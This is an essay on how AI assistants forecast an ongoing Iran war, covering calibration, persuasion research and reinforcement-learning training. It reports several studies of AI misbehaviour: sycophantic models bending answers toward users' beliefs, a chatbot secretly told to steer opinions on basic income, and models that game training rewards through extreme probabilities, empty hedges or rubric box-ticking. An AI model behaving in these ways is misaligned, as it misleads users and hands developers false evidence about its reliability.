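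Most of GPT-4o mini's shift also appeared when the opinion belonged to someone other than the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly reports that models moved toward a claim in the prompt whether or not it was the user's own, and that when a supposedly reliable source contradicted the user, they more often sided with the source. Some apparent flattery may therefore come from treating every statement in the prompt as evidence. If so, an assistant that has looked up how often regimes outlive their leaders should be harder to sway than one that has only the user's opinion.

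*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics and found that the models' stances shifted with the user's terms, premises and stated ideology. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models were much more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and even more so when the user wrote in the first person. An assistant can therefore turn "I think the mullahs are finished" into "Will the Islamic Republic still govern Iran in March 2031?" before making an estimate.

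The language of a question can change the answer. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian), the answers averaged −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. These were judgments about the war, not forecasts, but the gap is a reason to check whether an assistant gives the same probability to people who ask about Iran in Persian, Hebrew and English.

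The way users check answers may encourage sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) analyzes this mathematically. If people mostly check answers that surprise them, a model that is less reliable than its reputation does best by leaning toward what they already believe, because they are less likely to catch its errors there. Someone who hopes a regime will fall may accept a forecast of collapse without asking for a source. The assistant should always give its reason and its source, even when the user is pleased with the answer.

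### Four people who ask about the war

A woman in Toronto whose parents live in Tehran may ask what the war will change when she mainly wants to know whether they are safe. The assistant can ask what she would like to talk about and whether the family has a decision to make. It should start by saying that the heavy fighting has stopped but strikes continue, and leave out oil prices and the balance of power in the Gulf.

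If she asks whether heavy bombing will resume, the assistant should give her the same 30% (the invented figure from earlier) that it would give a shipping firm. It can add that the danger to any two people in a city of about nine million is far smaller than 30%, even if the bombing resumes. She can rely on that, unlike a promise that the war is over. If her parents are deciding whether to leave, the assistant should raise the risk even if she doesn't ask, because leaving it out would mislead them.

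Someone about to sell their investments needs to know that market prices already reflect public news. Oil traders reacted the same day to President Trump's hint of a deal in November. Expecting a long war is therefore a reason to sell only if other investors expect a shorter one and are wrong, which an assistant can rarely show. The assistant should ask when the person will need the money and how much of their savings is at stake, and should not guess next month's share prices.

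If a family in Dubai is thinking of moving abroad, the assistant should ask about deadlines and which steps they could undo. Renting out their apartment for a year would be easier to reverse than selling it. The assistant can also help them see whether the uncertainty matters. Suppose other careful forecasters put the chance of heavy bombing anywhere from 20% to 40%. If the family would stay at either figure, they don't need a better estimate. If they would stay at 20% and leave at 40%, the assistant should tell them the forecast is too rough to settle the decision.

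A partisan usually puts the desired answer in the question. A supporter of the war might write, "This has finished the regime, hasn't it?" and an opponent might write, "This has only made the regime stronger, hasn't it?" The assistant should give both the same estimate, 80%. It should also tell the supporter that most regimes outlive their leaders, and tell the opponent that the succession is weak and Iranians were protesting before the war. It should ask the opponent what "stronger" means, since a government can survive, and even gain control of a strait, while its economy shrinks. It should not compliment the user's insight, and it doesn't need to lecture anyone about bias.

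A student may ask for an essay arguing that the war will end American dominance in the Gulf. Askell and colleagues don't count a persuasive essay as a lie, because the user and Claude know that it may not express Claude's own view. The assistant should ask whether the teacher assigned the position, since a student who is still choosing may want to know which side has better evidence. It can draw on Vali Nasr's argument about a region of several competing powers, and should add the best objection, which might be that Gulf states still have no other protector with a comparable navy. The essay doesn't need a hedge in every sentence, but its facts have to be true. The assistant can give its own estimate in a separate note so the student doesn't mistake the essay for a forecast.

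### How much one assistant can sway people

Because an assistant gives similar answers to millions of people, one bad forecast could lead families, shipping firms and voters to make the same mistake at the same time.

AI can also be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by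 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

The AI lost its advantage over the debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and participants largely couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Another reason to keep answers short is therefore that a long answer about Iran could persuade people because it contains thirty claims, even if several are false.

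The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later.

The participants in those experiments had also agreed to a conversation with someone who might try to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested more ordinary use with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

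The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the hidden persuasion had a detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. Even so, its users rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

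The war in Iran came up in 0.7% of conversations, so a developer that wanted to secretly change opinions about it would have few chances. This fits Tadepalli's argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the strong effects found in studies haven't appeared in the real world. But someone who asks what the war will change has already raised the subject, so their situation is more like the open conversation. The main difference is that an honest assistant has no instructions to win them over, so 21 points is probably much too high a guess for how far a forecast with its reasons would change their mind. Neither experiment measured that effect.

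### Forecasts that help cause what they predict

A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash, so it can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Suppose that a bank has a 5% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each 10 points in a widely read forecast add 8 points to the risk by frightening depositors. (These numbers are invented.) If an assistant tells everyone 5%, the risk rises to 9%. If it corrects the forecast to 9%, the risk rises to about 12%. The only forecast that matches the risk it creates is 25%, because

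5% + 0.8 × 25% = 25%.

That forecast would be perfectly calibrated, but publishing it would make the bank five times as likely to fail. So accuracy is not enough for questions like this. The assistant should describe the bank's finances, including any known trouble, and explain which deposits the government insures. People with insured deposits have little reason to join a run, and telling them this makes a run less likely.

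The war raises similar questions about fuel shortages and Iran's currency, since people who expect a shortage may hoard fuel and people who expect the currency to fall may buy dollars. Whether Iran stays in the Non-Proliferation Treaty depends much more on a few leaders than on what the public expects. The regime's survival is somewhere in between, because people are more willing to protest when they think a government is about to fall. The assistant still shouldn't raise or lower its 80% estimate for that reason, since it would be secretly choosing which outcome to promote.

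### Giving a forecast without taking a side

For most questions about the war, the assistant should give its forecast. Declining would keep its forecasts from influencing society, but that influence is probably small when the assistant isn't trying to persuade, and people would lose a reasonably good estimate. They would still have to renew contracts and decide where to live, and many would turn to whichever commentator sounds most certain. Explaining which past cases the assistant counted, and how far other careful estimates might differ, makes it less likely that everyone will adopt the same number.

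A forecast can't settle who is right about the war, because the two sides disagree about how to weigh deaths, security and international law. A supporter can accept the 80% and believe the damage to Iran's nuclear program was worth it, while an opponent could expect the regime to fall and still think the attack was wrong.

To tell a forecast from a verdict, the assistant can ask whether a supporter and an opponent would accept the same rules for settling a bet on it. They could easily agree on rules for "Iran will be a party to the treaty on 1 March 2031", but not for "the war will prove to be a mistake". What looks like a forecast can contain a verdict if it uses words like "victory" or "liberation".

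Some arguments about who is right depend on forecasts. If a user defends the war because it will stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, the assistant should estimate how likely that is and mention Steven Cook's view that Iran's incentive to build one has grown. Refusing to answer because the subject is political would leave one side's argument untested against the evidence. If the user then asks whether the war was justified, the assistant can explain what someone would have to believe to answer yes or no.

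### When the question is about AI itself

"What will AI change in the long run?" is also about events still unfolding, but here the assistant's developer has money at stake. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic survey, found that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

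*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that the samples were 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and that the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. When the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median forecast for US economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public.

The staff may be right, since they work with AI every day and see how fast it improves. But they also chose to work at an AI company and gain if the company succeeds. The survey can't show how much each of these explains their views, and a user can't tell how much either has shaped Claude's answers.

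Some evidence suggests that a developer's leanings can enter a model during training. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared models from seven companies before and after post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behavior. Six of the seven shifted toward the developer's own country or region. The study did not examine commercial interests, but a company's optimism about its products could plausibly enter the same way.

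Askell and colleagues tell Claude not to favor Anthropic's interests when helping users, but it isn't obvious which predictions would favor them. An AI company may benefit from predictions of rapid progress if it wants investors, and from predictions of few job losses if it wants to avoid regulation. So readers can't correct for the company's interest by adjusting every forecast in one direction.

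Disclosure helps somewhat. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive, even though most of its claims were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found no such effect from merely labeling messages as AI-generated. The assistant should therefore state its maker's interest, as in "Anthropic makes this assistant and sells AI." That gives the reader a reason to check the forecast but doesn't make it more accurate.

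Outside sources let readers check the assistant's estimate, and readers may find them more credible. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15% of the 51,993 Americans Anthropic surveyed in late 2025 trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. An assistant should give its own estimate next to one from forecasters who don't work for an AI company, and explain why they differ. It should choose the forecasters before it knows whether their estimate is higher or lower than its own. Asking a rival company's assistant is a weaker check, because that company sells AI too.

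## Training a model to answer this way

A developer could put the advice in the earlier sections into a prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. This is easy to do, but it may not make the forecasts more accurate. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, searched automatically for better forecasting prompts and found that the wording barely affected performance.

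The most direct way to train a model is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a program adjusts the model to make attempts like those that received the most reward more likely.

### Learning from resolved events

For forecasting, reinforcement learning usually has five steps:

1. The developer picks an event that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff and writes a dated question, such as "As of 11 June 2026, how likely is President Trump to meet Iranian negotiators by 30 June?"
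2. The model receives only evidence published before that date.
3. It answers several times, often four or eight. Models choose their words partly at random, so the attempts reach different probabilities.
4. A scoring rule compares each probability with what happened.
5. The program makes the reasoning in the better attempts more likely in future, and the reasoning in the worse ones less likely.

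The developer repeats this with thousands of questions, because training on a single question can reward a wrong estimate. If an event with a 30% chance happens, the attempt that gave it the highest probability gets the most reward, even though 30% was the right answer. Over many unrelated events, the effect of luck mostly cancels out.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose that an event's true chance is p and the model states q. With probability p the event happens and the model's cost is (1 − q)². Otherwise the cost is q². The expected cost is therefore

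p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero when q = p and grows as the two move apart. The second reflects how unpredictable the event is, and the model can't reduce it. The model therefore gets the lowest average penalty by stating the true chance, which is why stating 70% did best in the earlier table of 100 claims. The model doesn't have access to the true chance, but the same argument applies to its best estimate.

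The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes extreme mistakes more than the Brier score does. Someone who gave 1% to an event that happened loses 4.6 points, and someone who gave 0.1% loses 6.9, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

The choice of proper scoring rule may not matter much. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several as rewards and tested the resulting models on 965 new questions. Every trained model had a lower Brier score than the original, and a lower calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

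A proper scoring rule can still produce dishonest forecasts if the program mishandles the fifth step. In the table below, a model makes four attempts at forecasting an event that has a 70% chance of happening. The credit for each attempt is the group's average Brier score minus that attempt's score.

| Attempt | Credit if it happens | Credit if it does not | Average credit | Average credit after dividing by the spread |
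|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

The 70% attempt earns the most average credit, as it should. But a popular training method called GRPO also divides each group's credits by their spread (the standard deviation). In this example, the spread is about three times as large when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the larger spread shrinks the penalties that discourage exaggeration, so the 90% attempt ends up with the highest average.

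Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, proved that this division can distort forecasts, and found that it made their model's probabilities too extreme. The model still picked the right outcome about as often, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Leaving out the division solves it. In a note from October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the division and says that this weakens the thesis's results on learning from outcomes.

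### Four systems from 2026

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that a program generated from news articles, with forecast horizons from days to several weeks. A separate model, which was given later news but not the forecasts, labeled whether each event had happened. On 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus, training lowered the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and halved the calibration error. The trained model also beat a model from the same family seven times its size, which scored 0.211.

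Before training, the model did hardly better than always answering 50% would, which scores 0.25. Much of the improvement may therefore come from correcting severe overconfidence, and a better starting model might gain less.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. It collects about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500. Each evening, the models search the web and make their forecasts. The next evening, the system looks up what happened and updates the models. Three small models improved over eight days of this training, and on some days of a separate test they beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

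The system discarded about 36% of the questions because they had no available answer after a day. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes useful questions. It also means that the models train only on questions that can be answered within a day, such as whether the temperature in Dallas will reach 84°F, and never on anything like the future of Iran's government.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose its own searches, while filters removed anything published after each question's date. They used 2,113 Polymarket questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days. On 265 later questions, the trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, scored 0.256.

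Afifi and colleagues describe this as finishing ahead of every leading model they tested, but they also call it a "near-tie", which is more accurate. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 15 percentage points, luck alone will shift the average gap between their scores by about 0.009 over 265 questions. If they differ by only 5 points, luck will shift it by about 0.003, which is still more than the gap of 0.002. With 15-point differences, it would take more than 20,000 questions to establish a gap that small.

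Both models also did slightly worse than always answering 50%, while market prices scored 0.189. The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues left out any whose market price implied a nearly certain outcome. Training did reduce the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, and raised the share of questions it answered from 79% to nearly all. The trained model also cost about a twentieth as much to run as Opus.

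One test question was whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The trained model was forecasting on 11 June 2026, but it searched for Trump's "2024 campaign" positions and lowered its estimate to 8%. It raised the estimate to 75% after finding an April article about current negotiations, then settled on 20% after noticing that Pakistan was mediating and that the question required Trump to be physically present. No meeting took place, so the forecast earned a good Brier score of 0.04. Opus had estimated 35% in a slightly different version of the test. A reward based only on the outcome could not penalize the trained model for its confusion about the year.

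Most of these systems forecast each event once. Ye and colleagues trained their system, AlphaBet, to forecast the same event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasts. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.771 for giving every outcome the same probability. This version of the Brier score adds up the errors on every possible outcome, so these scores aren't comparable with the others here.

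Training on one date per event reached only 0.668. The advantage of using several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days ahead and 0.017 for those made within three days of the end. This is encouraging for longer horizons, although the events resolved within months.

Ye and colleagues also tested where the improvement came from by giving different models the same articles. The articles AlphaBet found improved other models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. When AlphaBet and its untrained version read identical articles, AlphaBet scored about 0.06 better. Most of the benefit therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, which raises the question of whether a developer could get it with fewer resources.

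### Correcting the probabilities afterward

If a model's 80% forecasts come true 65% of the time, the developer can replace every 80% with 65% without changing the model. A method called isotonic regression learns such replacements from questions whose outcomes are known, without reversing the order of any two forecasts.

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) compared this with special training on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The two trained models were OpenForecaster, introduced in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), and Future-as-Label. The table gives their Brier scores.

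| Starting model | Original | Original with correction | Specially trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.137 (Future-as-Label) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.141 | 0.157 (OpenForecaster) |

The simple correction tied with one trained model and beat the other. Applying the correction to Future-as-Label too lowered its score to 0.134, so correction and training partly complement each other. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that combining the two tended to give the best calibration on classification tasks.

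However, a correction may not work on a different kind of question. On 3,208 questions from another prediction market, Kalshi, the same correction made Qwen3-32B slightly worse, raising its score from 0.238 to 0.244. Future-as-Label did even worse, at 0.258. Dai and colleagues got a better score, 0.228, with a small language model that reads the question before adjusting the probability.

Adjusting forecasts with a fixed formula is also risky. Some researchers think models hedge too much, so *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested a formula that moves every forecast away from 50%. The forecasts became slightly less accurate, with the Brier score rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

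Corrections of this kind can't teach a model which events are more likely than others. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that a correction reduced calibration error but barely changed how well the forecasts ranked outcomes. If a model gives Iran and Denmark the same chance of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the correction will change both forecasts to the same new number.

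*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), recommends comparing training and correction with the same model, data and computing budget. Otherwise, a developer may credit training with fixing a distortion that a simpler correction could have removed. For questions that resolve within months, a developer should try the correction first. But a developer can't yet learn a correction for forecasts about 2031, because there are no resolved examples.

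### Training the wording

These systems produce probabilities, but someone who asks what the Iran war will change wants a few readable paragraphs. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to score paragraphs. It defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who rely on its text make calibrated forecasts.

Band and colleagues trained their model in two stages. First, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model merged them into a summary that stated each claim with confidence matching how often it appeared. If nine drafts in ten named the same group as the singer's first, the summary might express 90% confidence in that claim. The researchers then trained the original model to write such summaries directly.

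In the second stage, the model wrote a paragraph, and a program acting as the reader used it to give a probability for each possible answer to a related question. The model's reward was the logarithmic score of that forecast. The model therefore lost reward if it misled the program by expressing too much confidence or if it left out relevant information it had.

Human readers also made better-calibrated forecasts from these paragraphs than from those of a model trained only to be factual, and their forecasts were about as accurate or more so. The improvement carried over to science questions and biographies. But Band and colleagues told readers to ignore their own knowledge, which few people with family in Tehran would do. They also used Llama 2 7B, which is now very old, and trained it on trivia questions, which already had answers.

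A developer could apply the same method to events that haven't resolved yet. The reader would see an answer about the war and then estimate, for example, whether the Islamic Republic will still govern Iran on a given date. The developer would score the estimate when that date arrives.

A program is a convenient reader, but it may not understand words as people do. Petridis and colleagues found that models take "possible" to mean a higher probability than people do. A model trained to write for another model could learn to use "possible" for a 50% chance, and people would then underestimate the risk. The developer should regularly check that people infer the same probabilities from the text as the program does. The programs and people in Band and colleagues' study mostly agreed, perhaps partly because the text often included percentages.

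Developers can also fix the wording after the model has written its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that does this and beats methods that rely on prompts. The result can only be as good as the confidence estimate the system starts from, so rewording would not correct a bad forecast about Iran.

### Rewarding only what the reader learns

Band and colleagues noticed that their models became more accurate partly by making less precise claims, which counted as correct because they were still true. A model trained on forecasts could likewise fill its answers with safe predictions.

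To prevent this, the developer can compare each forecast with the base rate. The reward is the Brier cost of simply stating the base rate, minus the cost of the reader's forecast. If b is the base rate, p is the true chance and q is the forecast, the expected reward is

(b − p)² − (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) cancels out, so the model no longer loses reward for discussing subjects that are hard to predict. Because the model can't change b, it still maximizes its expected reward by giving the probability it actually believes.

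In the table, the model states the true chance each time. The plain reward is 1 minus the expected Brier cost. (The figures are invented.)

| Claim | Base rate | Forecast | Plain reward | Reward over base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Non-Proliferation Treaty will still exist in 2031 | 99% | 99% | 0.99 | 0 |
| The Islamic Republic will still govern Iran in March 2031 | 85% | 80% | 0.84 | 0.0025 |
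| Shipping through Hormuz will be back to 80% of its 2025 level in early 2029 | 70% | 40% | 0.76 | 0.09 |

The plain reward is highest for the uninformative claim and lowest for the one that would most change a shipping firm's plans. Measuring the reward against the base rate reverses this order.

Exaggerating also lowers the expected reward. If the model gives 10% for shipping instead of 40%, its expected reward falls from 0.09 to zero, because 10% is as far from the true probability as the base rate was. If it gives 0%, the expected reward is −0.07.

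The developer should choose the questions and base rates before the model writes anything, and keep them hidden from it. A model that picked its own base rates could choose a poor reference class and earn credit for improving on it. With a fixed list, an answer earns nothing for a question it skips, because it leaves the reader with only the base rate. An answer that said only "The long-term effects remain to be seen" would therefore score zero. A small deduction for length would discourage the model from trying to cover every possible question.

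No published system appears to combine these pieces, so their combined effect on real answers is unknown. Base rates are also hard to agree on for some of the most interesting questions. For Iran's withdrawal from the treaty, the two reference classes discussed earlier gave less than 0.1% and 25%. If Iran stayed, a forecast of 10% would score worse than the first base rate and better than the second. The developer should either leave such questions out of training or use several base rates and reward only forecasts that beat them all.

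### Outcomes that arrive too late

All four systems train on events after the model's knowledge cutoff, because its training text might include the outcomes of earlier ones. The longest forecast horizon available for training is therefore the time since the cutoff. In December 2026, a model whose training text ends in early 2025 can be trained on horizons of less than two years. Developers usually replace a model long before a five-year forecast resolves.

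The developer could avoid the long wait for outcomes by training on indicators that resolve sooner. In July 2027, for example, it could score a model's forecast of whether heavy bombing would resume, but not its forecast of how the bombing would affect the regime's chances of surviving to 2031. This rewards the model for predicting the indicator, but not for understanding how the indicator bears on the long-term outcome. It may also teach the model to expect too little change over long periods.

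Another option is to score today's forecast against a later forecast instead of the outcome. Levy's experiments suggest why this could help. In one, a small model solved arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One copy was rewarded for being close to the answer. A second copy's reward depended on a simulated coin toss, with the answer as the percentage chance of heads. After 512 problems, the first copy got about 75% right. The second got about 65% right, no better than a third copy rewarded only for its formatting.

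When trained on the outcomes of real questions, Levy's models learned to answer 50% every time, which is the numerical equivalent of an empty hedge. Training on Polymarket prices worked better. It brought a small model's answers closer to the market price than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were, though the market price can itself be wrong. The flawed division of credits may explain part of the failure with outcomes, and the 2026 systems show that models can learn from outcomes. Even so, a probability contains more information than a single yes or no.

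For the five-year forecast about Iran's regime, a developer could ask skilled forecasters for a new estimate in a year's time and reward the model for having come close to it. If their estimates are well calibrated, the model still does best by stating its honest belief, but if they share a mistake, the model will learn it. Market prices could be used instead, but Xu and colleagues warn that these can reflect thin trading and herd behavior, and there is rarely a market for a date as distant as 2031.

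Training on past crises would provide long-term outcomes that are already known. A model that had read nothing written after June 1967 could estimate how long the Suez Canal would stay closed, and a program could score the answer immediately. But such a model would have far less text to learn from and would probably reason less well. There are also too few past crises to train on. Turtel and colleagues used more than 5,000 questions, and a hundred questions about the 1973 oil embargo would teach a model much less than questions about a hundred independent events. Training on so many questions about the embargo could also teach it that every oil shock ends the same way.

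A fourth approach is to grade the reasoning with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. For the Iran question, the list could include dated facts, a named reference class, a past case that ended differently and an indicator with a deadline. A grader can apply the rubric the same day, however far off the outcome is. A rubric that checked dates would also have caught the error when the model searched in 2026 for a 2024 campaign.

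Han and colleagues describe a UniPat AI system that learns from rubrics, and object that this leaves a gap between the reward and the real aim of accuracy. A model could learn to mention a reference class and then ignore it. To reduce that risk, the developer can apply the rubric to questions that resolve within weeks and keep only the items that correlate with better Brier scores. The remaining items may still be useless for ten-year forecasts, but the developer has no good reason to reward items that don't help even over a few weeks.

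Training on actual outcomes has the best evidence behind it, so developers should use it for the model's probabilities wherever the outcomes are known in time. Grading against a tested rubric is the most practical way to train the rest of a long-term answer. There are too few past crises to be the main source of training, but developers could use them to test whether the other methods have taught a model anything about the long run.

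### What raters teach

Developers also train assistants on people's preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and the model learns to write answers like the ones they choose. Raters who compared answers about the Iran war in March 2026 couldn't know which forecast would come true, so they had to judge by other qualities, such as how expert an answer sounded.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. Confident wording then improves an answer's chances in every such comparison, so a model trained to win them will learn to sound confident in nearly all its answers, not just 55% of them, unless another part of the training opposes this.

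*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research showing that models favor helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. It also cites a study in which models reported about 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. Neither result shows that raters cause this behavior. Band and colleagues cite more direct evidence that models trained on human feedback tend to be badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, although a simple correction fixes their calibration.

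Raters can also teach a model empty hedging. If they are instructed to mark down every error, they will find none in an answer that makes no checkable claim. A bland answer to a question about a war is also the least likely to annoy the war's supporters or opponents.

Scoring rules can have a similar effect. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* suggests that when a model gives an answer with low confidence, being right barely changes its Brier score, so the score does little to reward searching for a better answer. After the researchers added a reward for correct answers, OpenForecaster replied "Unknown" only about 4% of the time and made low-confidence guesses on hard questions instead.

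The problem remains after the outcome is known if raters still give an overall impression. If the Islamic Republic is in power in 2031, they will probably prefer "The regime is certain to survive" to "There is an 80% chance", because the certainty will seem insightful in hindsight. Xu and colleagues see a related danger in outcome-based training, which can encourage reasoning that merely explains the result. If the regime fell because of a coup, the training would reinforce every attempt that had predicted its fall, including those that had expected the blockade to cause it.

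Using a language model to rate answers costs less than using people, but Turtel and colleagues note that the rater may pass on its own biases and limitations. The rater also has no more information about 2031 than the model it is rating.

The developer can reduce these problems by using a scoring rule, rather than raters, to judge the probabilities. Raters, whether people or models, should check only what they can verify at the time, such as whether a source supports a claim and whether a condition is clear enough to resolve. The developer can also show raters pairs of answers that have the same forecast and evidence but differ in length or tone. If raters keep choosing the longer or more confident answer, their other ratings probably favor length or confidence too.

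### Training on reasons

A model trained only on hundreds of good answers about wars might learn what those answers look like without learning why they are good. It might then include irrelevant statistics, such as a survival rate for dictators, in answers about epidemics.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied the similar problem of getting older Claude models to behave well in situations unlike those in their training (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026). Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like the test improved scores on that test but not results in separate audits.

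This suggests that developers should also train a model on explanations of what makes a forecast good. These could include advice to someone who has written an empty hedge, or a story about an analyst who finds that a favorite historical comparison doesn't fit. A model trained on explanations of why "remains to be seen" is useless might avoid the phrase in answers about a bank failure, even if all its example forecasts were about wars.

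But Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehavior, not accuracy. Their result may well apply to avoiding empty hedges, which is partly a matter of disposition. Calibration is a skill, and a model can correctly explain why overconfidence is bad and still give 90% to claims that come true 70% of the time. Explanations could even do harm if the model learns to recite the case for base rates without improving its probabilities, since readers may trust the forecast more.

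A developer could settle much of this by training three copies of a model on equal amounts of text. The first would train on good answers about wars, the second on explanations of what makes such answers good, and the third on both. All three would answer questions about epidemics and market crashes whose outcomes would be known within a few months. For each copy, the developer would measure how far readers' forecasts beat the base rate and count the sentences that no outcome could contradict. If the second copy wrote fewer such sentences but its readers forecast no better, the explanations would have improved only its style.

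## Checking answers before and after the outcome is known

A tester can find some mistakes in a forecast of whether the Islamic Republic will last until March 2031 without waiting for that date. If an assistant gives the regime an 80% chance of surviving until then in one conversation and a 35% chance of falling by then in another, at least one figure must be wrong, because the two should add up to 100%.

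### Probabilities that have to add up

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten checks of this kind. The table applies four of them to Iran, using the invented figures from earlier sections.

| Check | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | The two chances add up to 100% | If the regime has an 80% chance of surviving until March 2031, it has a 20% chance of not surviving |
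| Rewording | Questions with the same meaning get the same answer | "Will it still govern?" and "Will it remain in power?" both get 80% |
| Implication | An event can't be likelier than something it guarantees | Unbroken rule until 2036 can't be likelier than unbroken rule until 2031 |
| Conditions | The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, is the chance of both | 30% × 70% = a 21% chance that heavy bombing happens and the regime survives |

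The tester should ask each question in a separate conversation. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found most models very consistent across the possible outcomes of a single event, but that is easier than staying consistent across separate questions.

Paleka and colleagues measured the inconsistency of a model's probabilities by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against them. A model failed a check if its probabilities were at least as inconsistent as giving two opposite outcomes a total of 110%. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the checks on opposite outcomes.

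Stronger models still make this mistake. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* describes a small model that takes GPT-5.1's forecasts on related questions, along with the reasoning behind them, and revises them together. This cut inconsistencies by 82–90% and the Brier score by 9.3%. Adjusting the numbers alone removed every inconsistency but lowered the Brier score by only 2.8%. When two forecasts conflict, it therefore helps to check which has the better reasons.

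Consistency is also a rough guide to accuracy. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, failures on the conditions check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the opposites check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so that check was much less reliable. The sample of forecasters was small, and better models may just be both more consistent and more accurate.

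A model that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and rewording, so training a model to pass them could teach it to hedge. Passing is therefore only weak evidence that the forecasts are good, although a failure does show that something is wrong. The checks' main advantage is that they work however far off the outcome is. Paleka and colleagues wrote 3,000 of them for questions that resolve by the end of 2028, and a developer can run them now.

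### Changing the wording or the news

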